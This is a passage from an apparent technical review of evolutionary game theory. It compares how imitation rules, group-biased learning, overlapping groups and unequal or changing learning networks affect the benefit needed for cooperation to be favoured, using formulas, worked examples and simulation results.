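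Whether cooperation succeeds in these two games also depends on the fixation test used. One test compares a lone cooperator's probability of taking over the population with the probability under neutral drift, and the other compares it with a lone defector's. Sheng and colleagues show that the two tests agree in linear games but can differ in others. For a snowdrift game in six groups of three under death-birth updating, their conditions imply that a lone cooperator passes the first test when r exceeds 1.27 but passes the second only when r exceeds 1.55. Between those values, a single mutant of either strategy is more likely to take over than under neutral drift.

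### From three games to every dilemma

A rule could lower the critical value in these three games and still do worse in a fourth. To rule this out, Lin and colleagues compare whole sets of games. They define a social dilemma by three requirements: everyone prefers to have more cooperators as companions, defectors earn more than cooperators in any mixed group, and a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. For each value of D, they consider the set of all such dilemmas in which selection favours cooperation.

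On a given regular hypergraph, selection provably favours cooperation at a higher D in every dilemma where it does so at a lower D. For example, if selection favours cooperation in a dilemma under (2,2), it also does so under (2,1), whatever the payoffs.

The proof uses a method from Peña, Wu and Traulsen and has two steps. First, in any social dilemma, the difference a_j − b_{m−1−j} never falls as j rises, because a cooperator benefits from more cooperating companions and a defector suffers from more defecting ones. Moving weight from low j to high j therefore cannot reduce the weighted sum.

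The second step is to show that a higher η moves weight in this direction, which it does if the F terms are concentrated at higher values of j than the G terms. For six groups of four, 22 per cent of the total F weight is at j = 0, compared with 32 per cent of the G weight. The cumulative shares are 46 and 68 per cent up to j = 1, and 72 and 100 per cent up to j = 2. The G terms have more of their weight at the low end at every step, so a larger η shifts the combined weight towards higher j. Lin and colleagues checked this property numerically for 96,040 combinations of k, m and starting share, and proved it for every hypergraph with (k − 1)(m − 1) above 1.

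Such a clean ranking is unusual for games with more than two players. Peña and colleagues show that two population structures can be impossible to rank, because each favours cooperation in some games where the other does not. For example, a population whose learners consult one group is better for cooperation in the threshold game than a population without structure, but worse in the snowdrift game. Both sets of weights are symmetric, so, by another of their results, the two populations favour cooperation in equal shares of all cooperation games, a class that also includes games without a dilemma.

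When learners consult two or more groups, the weights in the example are enough to compare the structured population with an unstructured one. The structured population favours cooperation in every dilemma where the unstructured one does, and in some others.

The theorem ranks rules by the set of dilemmas in which they favour cooperation, but it doesn't give the size of the difference between them. That difference can be very small, as the public goods game shows.

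### Simulations on regular and irregular networks

Lin and colleagues tested the critical values on a regular hypergraph of 500 people, each in six groups of four. They simulated seven rules in each of the three games, starting from a single cooperator or a single defector, with a selection intensity of 0.01. Each data point required 10 million runs because the fixation probabilities of cooperation and defection differ so little. In all three games, the difference changed sign close to the predicted critical value.

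The theory covers only regular hypergraphs, so they also ran simulations on four irregular ones:

| Network | Size | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 500 | Group size, with a mean of six; everyone is in six groups |
| Artificial | 500 | Number of groups per person, with a mean of six; all groups have six members |
| US Senate committees | 257 | As in the data |
| Classification of medicines | 237 | As in the data |

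In the artificial networks, the varying quantity follows a power law, with many small values and a few very large ones. The seven rules covered five levels of D, from 0 to 1, and the critical values generally fell as D rose. When learners consulted two people in each of two groups instead of two people in one group, D rose from 0 to 2/3 and the critical value fell by 11.6 per cent in the linear game, 13.3 per cent in the snowdrift game and 14.0 per cent in the threshold game. The theory predicts an 11.5 per cent reduction in the linear game for a regular network with six groups of six, so irregularity seems to have little effect on the size of the reduction.

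This is good evidence that the result does not depend on everyone having the same number of equally large groups. The ordering theorem does not extend to irregular networks, so a dilemma outside the three tested games could still change the ranking there. The two empirical networks also provide little evidence about social learning in practice, because imitation on them is simulated and the second network's nodes come from a catalogue of medicines and are not people.

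### Overlapping groups

Real social groups most obviously violate the assumption about overlap, so two role models whom D counts as separate sources may share a pot.

Short loops can make this kind of approximation inaccurate, as work on games played on ordinary networks shows. In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) modelled populations where each individual plays one game with all its neighbours under death-birth updating. Their predictions agreed well with simulations on random networks, which have few short loops. On lattices, and on rings where everyone had at least four neighbours, cooperation needed a higher benefit than predicted.

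The error could even change the conclusion. In the volunteer's dilemma, one cooperator is enough to produce a benefit for everybody, and each cooperator bears the full cost. The approximation implied that network structure would always make cooperation easier in this game. But in simulations where players had six or more neighbours, cooperation was harder on rings and lattices than in an unstructured population. *Threshold games and cooperation on multiplayer graphs* (2016) likewise found that structure can inhibit cooperation when a minimum number of players must cooperate, including on networks that resemble real social networks.

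Overlap has the opposite effect in the linear public goods game. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* gives a formula for its version of death-birth updating that includes overlap. For a large regular hypergraph, it becomes

r* = m / (1 + 1/k + θ),

where θ measures overlap and is zero if no two groups share more than one person. With six groups of four and no overlap, r* is 3.43, as before. Now suppose that each person's six groups form three pairs, and that the two groups in each pair have one further member in common. This makes θ equal to 1/18 and lowers r* to 3.27. For learners who pick one group at random and then favour its successful members, the corresponding formula contains no overlap term, so overlap leaves their critical value unchanged.

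In the linear game, overlap seems to widen the gap between learners who consult one group and those who consult all groups. Its effect on (2,1), which that formula does not cover, is less clear. Without overlap, (2,1) has an advantage of less than 2 per cent over death-birth updating, so an overlap that lowers one critical value by 5 per cent could easily reverse their order.

Exact calculations could settle such cases in principle, but existing methods for games on hypergraphs require solving a system of equations whose size grows as N^(m+1). For 500 people in groups of four, N^(m+1) is 500⁵, or about 31 trillion. Sheng and colleagues consider the exact approach infeasible for groups of four or more, so for now the main way to check the approximation is to run simulations on networks with known amounts of overlap.

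### Strong selection and a single shared rule

With an intensity of selection of 0.01, a learner who consults one other person has a 50.25 per cent chance of copying that person if their payoff is 1 higher than the learner's. Many people would respond more strongly to such a difference. The derivation also assumes that payoffs don't affect how similar group members are, which is false when payoffs largely determine who copies whom. The effect of D might then change, as the effect of weighting one's own payoff can.

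The contest does not depend on weak selection, because a cooperator and a defector in the same group receive the same share of that group's pot however strongly learners respond to payoffs. Strong selection could change how much this matters, since clusters would then form through success as well as chance. The theorem on D does not cover strong selection.

Everyone in the model also follows the same rule. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* describes this as a limitation of its analysis, since people may learn in different ways. A population's D could then be an average over learners who consult one group and learners who consult several, and the formula for η does not include a way to combine the two kinds of learner.

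A single shared rule also leaves out the individual's reasons for choosing it. Cooperation has better prospects if the whole population consults diverse sources, but this does not mean that a person does better by seeking them out. Someone who switches from one group to two bears the burden of getting the extra information alone, while everyone shares any gain in cooperation. Diverse learning may therefore pose a small social dilemma, which a model with a fixed rule cannot address.

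## Choosing a successful group before choosing a person

Lin and colleagues' learners pick groups at random, regardless of how well each group is doing. People may instead look for a successful group first and then for someone in it to copy. *Empirical evidence for the spread of cooperation through copying successful groups* investigates this kind of imitation in two public goods experiments. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* compares five rules that differ in how learners use success at each step. The best of these rules has a lower critical value than any rule in Lin and colleagues' framework, which raises the question of whether diversity is what matters.

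### Five two-stage rules

The learner selects one of its groups and then one person in that group. It can make each choice at random or favour success, by selecting a group with probability proportional to its members' average fitness, or a person with probability proportional to that person's fitness.

Suppose a learner belongs to a choir and a work team. The other singers are two cooperators with fitness 2 and a defector with fitness 5, and the three colleagues are defectors with fitness 1. Excluding the learner, average fitness is 3 in the choir and 1 in the team. A learner that favours successful groups therefore picks the choir with probability 3/4. If it then copies a random singer, it becomes a cooperator with probability 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2. If it also favours successful singers, the probability falls to 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3, because the defector is the fittest of the other singers. A learner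 that picks a group at random and then favours its successful members becomes a cooperator with probability 1/2 × 4/9 = 2/9.

For a very large population where everybody belongs to k groups of m people, and no two groups share more than one person, the critical values are:

| Choice of group | Choice of person | Critical value r* | Six groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| By success | At random | km/(k + m − 1) | 2.67 |
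| By success | By success, learner excluded | km/(k + 1) | 3.43 |
| By success | By success, learner included | km(m + 1)/(km + k + m − 1) | 3.64 |
| At random | By success | m | 4.00 |
| At random | At random, then pairwise comparison | m | 4.00 |

The rule in the top row is group-biased imitation. Individual-biased imitation instead picks a group at random and then favours its successful members.

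In a finite population of N people, the value in the last two rows becomes m(N − 1)/(N − m). *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* shows that the rule in the last row never helps to solve a dilemma on irregular hypergraphs either, the same limitation already described for individual-biased imitation.

The paper checks its formulas with half a million simulation runs per setting, on four artificial hypergraphs in which group size, the number of groups per person, both or neither varied. The simulated critical values were close to the predicted ones, and the predictions were also accurate on five empirical networks.

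### Why the group's payoff is a better guide

The paper explains the ranking by two effects. Groups with more cooperators have higher average payoffs, so favouring successful groups makes learners more likely to copy cooperators. Defectors usually earn more than cooperators in the same group, so favouring successful people within a group makes learners more likely to copy defectors. Group-biased imitation has only the first effect, which helps cooperation, while individual-biased imitation has only the second, which harms it.

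A group as a whole gains from a contribution whenever r is above 1, but group-biased imitation needs an r of 2.67. This is because a group's average payoff includes what its members earn and lose elsewhere.

Take a cooperator in the choir who belongs to six groups of four and puts 1 into each, or 6 in total. The choir's members receive the whole return, r, on the contribution to the choir. From each of the other five groups, only the cooperator's own share, r/4, comes back to a member of the choir. The choir's members together therefore receive r + 5r/4 = 2.25r, which exceeds the 6 that the cooperator paid if r is above 2.67. In general, the condition is

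r + (k − 1)r/m > k,

which gives exactly the critical value in the table.

At r = 3, for example, the cooperator's contributions cost 6 and bring the choir's members 6.75. The cooperator gets back only 4.5 and does worse than a defector in the same position. A learner who judges the choir by its average sees the gain, while one who compares individual singers sees mainly the cooperator's loss.

Because the singer is chosen at random, each defector in a successful choir is as likely to be copied as each cooperator. Cooperation can still spread because a choir in which the role model cooperates has, on average, 1.2 more cooperators than one in which the role model defects. The role model accounts for 1 of these, and the slight resemblance between group members described earlier accounts for the other 0.2.

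The paper concludes that alternating "optimality and randomness" works better than excessive greediness. Choosing the person at random helps because it removes a bias towards defectors, but choosing both the group and the person at random would leave the outcome to chance.

The advantage of group-biased imitation grows with group size. For people in two groups of 100, the critical value is 1.98 under group-biased imitation, 66.7 if learners favour success at both steps and exclude themselves, and 100 under individual-biased imitation. In groups of two, group-biased imitation has the same critical value as death-birth updating, because the chosen group contains only one other person.

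However, a low critical value doesn't guarantee a strong effect. As one group comes to include nearly the whole population, group-biased imitation approaches random copying, and payoffs gradually lose their influence on who takes over.

### Groups that share several members

Overlap between groups lowers the critical value under death-birth updating, and it also helps cooperation under the other rules that favour successful groups. The paper measures overlap by squaring the number of members each pair of groups shares, adding up the squares and rescaling the total. For regular hypergraphs, this measure, C, is the average share of a person's contribution to one group that goes to members of another of that person's groups. If any two groups share at most one person, C is 1/m, because the contributor is the only member of the other group who receives a share.

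The critical value for group-biased imitation is then

r* = (N − m) / [N/k + N(1 − 1/k)C − m],

or k/[1 + (k − 1)C] in a very large population. The paper compares three hypergraphs in which everybody belongs to two groups of four. Its formulas imply these critical values for very large populations:

| Members shared with neighbouring groups | C | Group-biased | Both, learner excluded | Both, learner included | Individual-biased |
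|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One with each of four groups | 1/4 | 1.60 | 2.67 | 3.08 | 4 |
| Two with each of two groups | 1/2 | 1.33 | 2.40 | 2.86 | 4 |
| Three with one group and one with another | 5/8 | 1.23 | 2.29 | 2.76 | 4 |

The paper attributes the improvement to more frequent interaction, but everybody plays two games in all three hypergraphs. The hypergraphs differ in how often the same people meet again. When two groups share members, a contribution to one also raises the average payoff of the other, so a group's average payoff reflects more of its cooperators' contributions.

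Overlap also explains the paper's finding that two-stage rules generally favour cooperation more than rules that choose directly among all neighbours. Suppose a learner favours success at both steps and excludes itself. The chance of selecting the choir is proportional to the singers' average fitness, and the chance of then selecting a particular singer is that singer's share of the choir's total fitness. If the groups are the same size, multiplying these chances cancels the choir's total. In the first example, the two cooperating singers have a combined fitness of 4 out of a total of 12, which gives the same 1/3 as before.

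This rule is therefore identical to death-birth updating when groups are equal in size and share no other members. The two rules differ when groups vary in size or overlap, because a person who shares several groups with the learner has several chances to be copied. The paper reports a clear advantage for the two-stage version on a network of 57 members of the US Congress and 108 bills they sponsored. It finds the largest differences where groups are large and overlap strongly.

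### When imitation rules evolve too

So far, everyone has followed the same fixed imitation rule. In *When groups attract*, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2026) let the rules spread along with the behaviour. Each person has a strategy (cooperation or defection) and one of three imitation rules: group-biased, individual-biased or biased at both steps. A learner uses its current rule to find a role model, then copies both the strategy and the rule of that role model. Occasionally, a learner instead adopts a random combination of strategy and rule, so no strategy or rule disappears for good. Cooperation counts as successful if cooperators make up more than half the population on average in the long run.

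The study first gave everyone the same rule and calculated critical values for 24 empirical populations of 31 to 510 people. The groups came from records of legislation, scientific papers, physical contact, email, online communities, reviews, and question-and-answer threads. Group-biased imitation had the lowest critical value in all 24. In the five political networks, which consist of US legislators grouped by bills or committees, the mean critical values divided by average group size were:

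| Rule | r* divided by average group size |
|---|---|
| Group-biased | 0.103 |
| Biased at both steps | 0.846 |
| Individual-biased | 1.207 |

In a group of average size, this ratio is the fraction of a contribution that the contributor gets back. Group-biased imitation can therefore favour cooperation when contributors get back only about a tenth of what they give, whereas individual-biased imitation can do so only when they get back more than they give. This result doesn't depend on how the legislators behaved, since only the groups come from the data, while the game and the learning come from the model.

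The same ranking appeared across 2,979 artificial hypergraphs of 30 people. Among 12,082 artificial hypergraphs of six to eight people, the ratio was below 1 in 99.69 per cent under group-biased imitation, 0.14 per cent under bias at both steps and 0.02 per cent under individual-biased imitation.

When all three rules evolve together, cooperators are more likely than defectors to use the group-biased rule. A cooperator with this rule tends to learn from groups with many cooperators and so keep cooperating, while a cooperator who favours successful individuals is more likely to copy a defector. Defectors who use the group-biased rule tend to become cooperators, which makes the rule less common among defectors. *When groups attract* describes the rule and cooperation as reinforcing each other.

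The effect can be modest. In a network of historians who wrote papers together, cooperators with the group-biased rule made up 15.1 per cent of the population, compared with 12.8 per cent for cooperators with the individual-biased rule and 12.7 per cent for those with the rule biased at both steps. Without selection, each of the six combinations of strategy and rule would have a share of 16.7 per cent. Cooperators made up 40.6 per cent in total, less than the 50 per cent expected without selection, although cooperation was still associated with the group-biased rule.

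A larger comparison covered 16,469 artificial hypergraphs of 100 people. Where cooperation was more common, the group-biased rule was more common too, with a rank correlation of 0.75. But where it was the most common rule, its lead was usually marginal, and elsewhere its share could fall well below a third. These calculations also set r at 1.17 times the average group size, so contributors to an average group got back more than they put in. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the reinforcement is strong enough to overcome a real dilemma.

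Letting the rules evolve also removes much of the benefit of group-biased imitation. Under weak selection, the three rules have roughly equal shares. The effect of the rule biased at both steps is the sum of the effects of the other two, so a population with all three rules has the same critical value as one that uses only the rule biased at both steps. For six groups of four, that critical value is 3.64, compared with 2.67 when everyone uses the group-biased rule.

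The study only partly explains why individuals would adopt a way of learning that benefits everyone. A rule can spread because people copy it along with a strategy, but the model assumes that using any of the three rules takes no effort. In practice, finding out how several groups are doing would take effort, which could easily outweigh an advantage of two or three percentage points.

*When groups attract* also finds that cooperation does best at intermediate group sizes, though its analysis gives such an optimum only if people belong to fewer than two groups on average. That condition comes from a finite-population formula that doesn't match the paper's own formula for very large populations. The corresponding formula in *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* does match the large-population result, and it gives an optimum of roughly √(N/k) − 1 people per group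 without that restriction. With N = 100 people in k = 4 groups each, the best group size is four. The gain is small, since r* divided by group size is 0.906 in groups of four and 0.934 in groups of two.

If the entire population forms one group, there is no other group to compare it with, and cooperators always make up less than half of the population. Linking several such groups through one shared member, or through a group with one member from each, can raise cooperators above half. The study shows this at the break-even point, where contributing brings no net loss, so the result is weaker evidence about harsher conditions.

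The study also had six language models choose between the imitation rules, and on average their choices slightly favored the rule that uses both group and individual success. This shows how the models respond to descriptions of the rules, but it doesn't show which rule would spread in a population.

### Does this contradict the diversity result?

The three models differ in several assumptions, which could in principle explain their different critical values:

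| | Lin and colleagues' (s,q) rules | Five fixed two-stage rules | Evolving rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can learners select themselves? | Only in one variant | Depends on the rule | Yes |
| Payoffs from several groups | Averaged | Averaged | Added up |
| Random exploration | No | No | Yes |
| Test of success | Cooperators are likelier to take over than equally many defectors | A lone cooperator's chance of taking over exceeds 1/N | Cooperators exceed half on average |
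| Same for groups of all sizes | r | r/m | r |

On large regular hypergraphs, these differences have little effect. Summing payoffs instead of averaging them multiplies everyone's payoff by k, which only makes selection stronger. A group-biased learner who may select itself keeps its strategy more often, whether it cooperates or defects. The two studies of two-stage rules therefore give the same formula for group-biased imitation, despite their different tests of success.

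The assumptions matter more on irregular networks. When payoffs are summed across groups, people who belong to many groups can gain or lose much more than others. Exploration also makes neighbours less alike. The political networks' ratio of 0.103 is therefore not directly comparable with the reductions that Lin and colleagues found on their irregular hypergraphs.

Four of the five two-stage rules fit the diversity result exactly. The two rules that pick a random group use a single source, so D is 0 and the critical value equals the group size, as Lin and colleagues predict. The rule that favours success at both steps and excludes the learner is death-birth updating. It has a D of 0.88 and a critical value of 3.43 in both theories.

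In the version that includes the learner, the learner is a candidate in each of its six groups, so it has a quarter of the total weight, compared with 1/19 under ordinary imitation updating. The calculation therefore has to weight each pair by the product of its members' weights, as in the earlier check on networks of pairs. This gives a diversity of 15/29, or 0.52. With this value, Lin and colleagues' formula gives 3.64, the same as in the table of two-stage rules.

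Group-biased imitation is the exception. Its critical value of 2.67 is well below 3.37, the lowest that any (s,q) rule can reach with six groups of four. This is consistent with the ordering theorem, which covers only learners who judge each role model by that person's own payoff. But it limits the broader claim by Lin and colleagues that diversity is the "decisive feature" of imitation rules.

The exception comes from how learners use information, not from the variety of their sources. A group-biased learner and a death-birth learner both consult all 18 people in their six groups, so any measure based only on where the information comes from would be the same for both. Yet their critical values are 2.67 and 3.43, respectively. The group-biased learner credits each person with the average payoff of the group, while the death-birth learner uses that person's own payoff.

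Group-biased imitation still requires varied sources, because a learner who looks at only one group has nothing to compare it with and copies a random member. A learner who compares two randomly chosen groups makes the same kind of comparison as one who looks at all six, so two groups are enough for the full reduction in the critical value, and only the strength of selection differs.

With six groups of four, the critical value is 4 when learners compare individuals within one group. It falls to 3.37 when they compare individuals from different groups, and to 2.67 when they also judge those individuals by their groups' average payoffs. Diversity accounts for slightly less than half of the total reduction, and judging by group averages accounts for the rest.

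This further reduction depends on group success being a sign of cooperation. In these models, groups of the same size turn contributions into benefits equally well, so a richer group usually has more cooperators in or around it. A real team may instead be rich because it has better equipment or an easier task. *When groups attract* suggests that institutions could encourage cooperation by publicising successful groups. But if those groups succeed for other reasons, people who copy a random member could pick up defection as easily as cooperation.

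## Unequal and changing access to information

In most of the models so far, everyone consults the same number of people. In real life, one employee may see how every team is doing while another sees only how the person at the next desk is doing. This inequality between learners is separate from D, which measures the variety of one learner's sources. If everyone consults one relative and one colleague, D is 1 and access is equal. If one choir member consults twenty singers and the others consult two each, D is 0 for all of them, but access is very unequal.

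Whether unequal access to information helps cooperation depends on what else the inequality changes. Someone with many learning links can observe many people, but in most models many people can also observe them, and being observed seems to matter more.

### Measuring inequality

The interaction network specifies who plays with whom, and the learning network specifies who can observe and imitate whom. *Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* defines information heterogeneity as

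ξ = (mean of the squared number of learning links) / (mean number of learning links)².

For example, in a ring of five people, each person is linked to the two people beside them. In a star of five people, one person is linked to the other four, who have no other links.

| Network | Learning links per person | Mean | Mean square | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Star | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | 4 | 1.56 |

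The lowest possible value of ξ is 1, when everyone has the same number of links. Doubling everyone's links leaves ξ unchanged, so it measures inequality rather than the amount of information.

### Playing with some people and learning from others

Most models use one network for both playing and learning. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, separated the two. Suppose that everybody has P game partners and M role models, and that B people are both. For the donation game with death-birth updating in a very large population, selection favours cooperation if

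b/c > P × M / B.

Imitation makes people resemble their role models, but not the people they only play with. When a cooperator and a defector compete to be copied, the paper's formulas imply that the cooperator has on average B/M more cooperating game partners than the defector. The cooperator gives up c for each of its P partners and receives b from each one that cooperates, so it does better than the defector if b × B/M exceeds Pc. When the two networks are identical, B/M is 1 and the condition becomes the familiar b/c > k.

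| Game partners | Role models | Both | Critical ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | never favoured |

Adding six strangers as role models, or replacing half of the role models with strangers, doubles the critical ratio. Ohtsuki and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between the networks always makes cooperation harder, but their own formula gives an exception (second row). If everybody loses half of their learning links and the rest still lead to game partners, the critical ratio stays at 6.

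Learning from strangers also reduced cooperation in simulations by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation in Networks Where the Learning Environment Differs from the Interaction Environment*. Each player had four game partners and learned by comparing itself with one random role model. The long-run share of cooperators fell as strangers replaced game partners in the learning network, but replacing a fifth of the links had only a small effect.

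In a second set of simulations, learners sometimes consulted a game partner and sometimes someone from a separately generated network. Cooperation did slightly better when that outside network was scale-free than when everyone in it had the same number of links. It did much better when the interaction network was scale-free. In this model, a player's payoffs add up over all their games, so an unequal interaction network also makes payoffs unequal, which an unequal learning network doesn't do directly.

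In *Cooperation enhanced by the difference between interaction and learning neighborhoods*, Wu and Wang (2007) found that cooperation can increase when players also learn from some players who are not their game partners. Their players each had four game partners on a square grid and updated their strategies by pairwise comparison with little noise. Cooperation increased most when players could also learn from their next-nearest neighbours. When players could learn from the whole population and updated one at a time, cooperators died out whatever the cost of cooperating. Wu and Wang attribute the disagreement with the earlier formula to the update rule and strong selection, which is plausible because the formula applies only to death-birth updating under weak selection.

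In one study, some players also had many more learning links than others. Cooperation first rose and then fell as this learning network became more unequal. But the average number of links also rose, so the result doesn't show the effect of inequality alone.

### Learning links that come and go

*Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* keeps the interaction network fixed while the learning network changes. Players use death-birth updating but can copy only those they are currently linked to in the learning network, which is replaced after a set number of revisions. The paper assumes weak selection and uses fixation probabilities to test for the evolution of cooperation.

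The study used records of contacts in an office, a high school and a village in Malawi. Any two people who met during the recording play the donation game with each other throughout, but they can learn from each other only during periods in which they met. These periods lasted 2 to 24 hours in the office, 4 to 24 hours in the school and one to four days in the village.

In all three places, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio was lower than when everybody could always observe all their game partners. Shorter periods lowered it further, although they left people with fewer learning links at any one time. The pattern remained when the researchers shuffled the contact times or switched links on at random, so the daily rhythms of the office or school do not explain it. As in the study of US legislators, only the network comes from the data.

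Sparser learning networks have fewer links per person and are more unequal. If each of eight links is active with probability one half, some people will have two active links and others six. To separate the two effects, the study fixed the interaction network as a lattice with eight neighbours per person and changed only the learning network. With all eight learning links, the critical ratio was 20.44, which is what Wang and colleagues' formula gives for 25 people. It was still 20.44 when everybody kept six links or everybody kept four. It fell when some people kept more links than others while the average stayed at four or six, and it fell further as ξ rose.

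The equal case agrees with the second row of the table above. Here, less information does not change the critical ratio, but distributing information unequally lowers it.

### Why unequal links help

The study derives an exact formula for the critical ratio, based on random walks over the two networks, and an approximation that is easier to interpret. In a very large population, the approximation becomes

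(b/c)* ≈ 1/R,

where R is the "reciprocity intensity". To calculate R, pick a person with probability proportional to their number of learning links. Then follow one random learning link and one random game link, in either order. R is the average chance of ending up back at the same person. If everybody has d neighbours and the networks are identical, R is 1/d and the critical ratio is d.

R is high when the people who benefit from somebody's cooperation are also likely to copy that person. If they do, they start cooperating too and return the benefit.

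When everybody has d game partners and learns only from some of them, R depends on how unequal linked people are. For each learning link, divide one person's number of learning links by the other's, in both directions, and average these ratios over the whole network. The critical ratio is then about

2d / (1 + average ratio).

Suppose everyone has six game partners. A quarter of the population has learning links to all six, and the rest have learning links to only two, both in the well-connected quarter. Each learning link then joins someone with six links to someone with two. The ratios of their link counts are 3 and 1/3, which average 1.67, so the critical ratio falls from 6 to 12/2.67 = 4.5.

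The gain arises because the two people on a link can differ in how many learning links they have. Someone with only two learning links copies each role model half the time, so a well-connected cooperator soon converts many of the people it helps, and they help it in return. The well-connected cooperator is also less likely to copy any particular partner's defection, because it has six people to learn from.

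The study's formula expresses the average ratio as ξ plus a correction that depends on who is linked to whom. In this example, ξ is 1.33 and the correction adds 0.33. The correction can also cancel the benefit of inequality. If each person in one half of the population has six learning links, each person in the other half has two, and almost all links stay within a half, ξ is 1.25 but the average ratio is close to 1. The approximation then predicts almost no gain. ξ is therefore a useful summary for learning networks that form at random, but what lowers the critical ratio is inequality between people who learn from each other.

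### Being well informed or being widely observed

Wang and colleagues had also studied unequal learners, and found that the inequality did not help cooperation. In their simulations, 100 people had five neighbours each and consulted three of them on average. In one version everybody consulted exactly three, and in two others the number varied between one and five. When learners ignored their own payoff, all three versions had the same critical ratio. When learners took it into account, cooperation did best if everybody consulted three.

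The harm in the second case comes from the diminishing returns already seen for six neighbours. Consulting two neighbours instead of three raises the critical ratio by more than consulting four instead of three lowers it, so people who consult fewer than average do more harm than those who consult more can offset.

The benefit of unequal learning links in the later study still needs explaining, because learners in its main model also ignore their own payoff. The two models differ in how people are observed. In Wang and colleagues' model, a learner draws a new random sample of neighbours at every revision, so someone who consults all their neighbours is no more likely than anyone else to be in a neighbour's sample. In the later model, learning links are two-way and last for some time, so a person who can observe many others is also a role model for many others.

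The table below shows the difference for the example with six game partners. In both columns, a quarter of the population consults six people and the rest consult two. The first two rows give the average number of times that others copy a person when everybody revises once and payoffs have no influence.

| | Fresh random samples | Lasting two-way links |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a person who consults six | 1 | 3 |
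| Copies of a person who consults two | 1 | 1/3 |
| Critical ratio, very large population | 6 | 4.5 |

Learners differ in their access to information by the same amount in both columns, but some people become more influential than others only when the links last. Lasting links alone cannot explain the lower ratio, since removing learning links equally from everybody left the ratio at 20.44 on the lattice.

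In the temporal study, the gain was larger when each learning network lasted longer, and it could almost disappear when the network changed after every ten revisions. If the network changed at random after every revision, each learner would see a fresh random sample, as in Wang and colleagues' model. So inequality within each learning network helps cooperation if it lasts, but the change from one network to the next does not.

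Neither study varies only how much players are observed. *Cooperation enhanced by inhomogeneous activity of teaching for evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma games* (Szolnoki and Szabó, 2007) does, under stronger selection. Every player had four neighbours and used pairwise comparison. In one version, a random half of the players had a low "teaching activity", so others were only a tenth as likely to copy them. Cooperation rose substantially, and in some conditions defectors died out. Making half of the players only a tenth as likely to copy others made no relevant difference, and neither did weakening random links equally in both directions.

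This is the most direct test of the explanation, and the result supports it, because unequal influence helped cooperation but unequal readiness to learn didn't. However, the model differs from the other two in its update rule and strength of selection, and Szolnoki and Szabó could not find a simple mechanism behind their result. The effect also vanished when there was almost no noise. *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (2007) reports a similar gain in the public goods game, and the review *Coevolutionary games* (2009) compares players with high teaching activity to the hubs of a scale-free network.

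Some older models make influence unequal through how learners choose role models. A learner picks each neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's number of links raised to a power α, sometimes called a "diversity parameter". With α = 0, neighbours with 2, 3 and 10 links are equally likely to be chosen. With α = 1, the neighbour with 10 links is chosen two-thirds of the time. The parameter sets how strongly learners favour well-connected neighbours, so it has no effect on a regular network, where everyone has the same number of links. Despite its name, it does not measure the variety of a learner's sources or inequality in access to information.

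### Who should have the most learning links?

Inequality has a different effect when people play and learn on the same network. According to *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks* (2010), b/c must exceed the average number of neighbours that people's neighbours have for cooperation to be favoured. On a randomly linked network, this threshold equals ξ times the average number of neighbours, so an average of six and a ξ of 1.5 give a critical ratio of 9. On an infinite scale-free network, the critical ratio can be infinite.

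*Evolution of cooperation with temporal information* also finds that inequality raises the critical ratio in this case. For 100 people with six neighbours each, the ratio starts at 6.68. It rises with ξ if both networks become unequal together, and falls if only the learning network does. The benefit disappears because, when the networks are identical, the definition of R makes it equal to 1 divided by the average number of neighbours, however unequal the network is.

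The study then uses its formula to design learning networks. Its algorithm, GenUINe, ranks people and adds learning links until the network has a chosen number, with higher-ranked people more likely to receive them. The researchers applied it to two artificial networks and to the office and village data. Cooperation needed the lowest benefit when people with few game partners received the most learning links, a higher benefit when people were ranked at random, and the highest when people with many game partners received the most links.

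Strong inequality can leave some people with no learning links. In simulations with one fixed, highly unequal learning network, cooperation spread through the connected part of the population and then stopped. When the network changed from time to time, new links reached the people who had been left out, and cooperation could take over completely. Starting the sequence with the networks that had the highest R gave the lowest critical ratios, with a reduction of nearly half in the best cases.

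These results are for learners who ignore their own payoff. Unequal learning links also helped cooperation under imitation updating, but having fewer links then has a separate drawback, because it gives the learner's own payoff more weight.

### Hubs that rely on their own experience

Learners can also differ in how they use what they see. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* gives each person in the model of Wang and colleagues their own sample size, s, and self-weight, θ. These differences did not increase cooperation on a regular network, but on networks with hubs, the effect depended on who consulted more people and who gave themselves more weight.

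With the average sample size fixed, cooperation did best when hubs consulted more neighbours than other people did. Small differences in sample size were best when everyone gave themselves a lot of weight, but large differences were better when nobody gave themselves any.

This seems to contradict GenUINe, which works best when people with few game partners get the most learning links, but the two studies vary different things. GenUINe's links also determine who can be copied. When a hub consults more neighbours, others don't observe it any more often, and the only effect is that competition among its own neighbours becomes more sensitive to their payoffs.

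When the average self-weight was fairly high, cooperation did better if hubs had higher self-weights than other people, and worse if they had lower ones. When the average was low, the opposite arrangement was slightly better. With other people's self-weights fixed at a high level, raising the hubs' self-weight first increased the critical ratio and then lowered it. Hubs with a high enough self-weight supported cooperation even better than if they had ignored their own payoff. In regular networks, by contrast, more self-weight always hurts cooperation in the donation game.

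A related model in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation* (Meng, Cornelius and colleagues, 2023) suggests why. In it, people can revise their strategies at different rates under death-birth updating. When everybody revised equally often, cooperation needed a higher benefit-to-cost ratio on a scale-free network than on the other three types of network simulated. When people revised at a rate of 1 divided by their number of neighbours, the scale-free network needed the lowest ratio, which could fall below the average number of neighbours.

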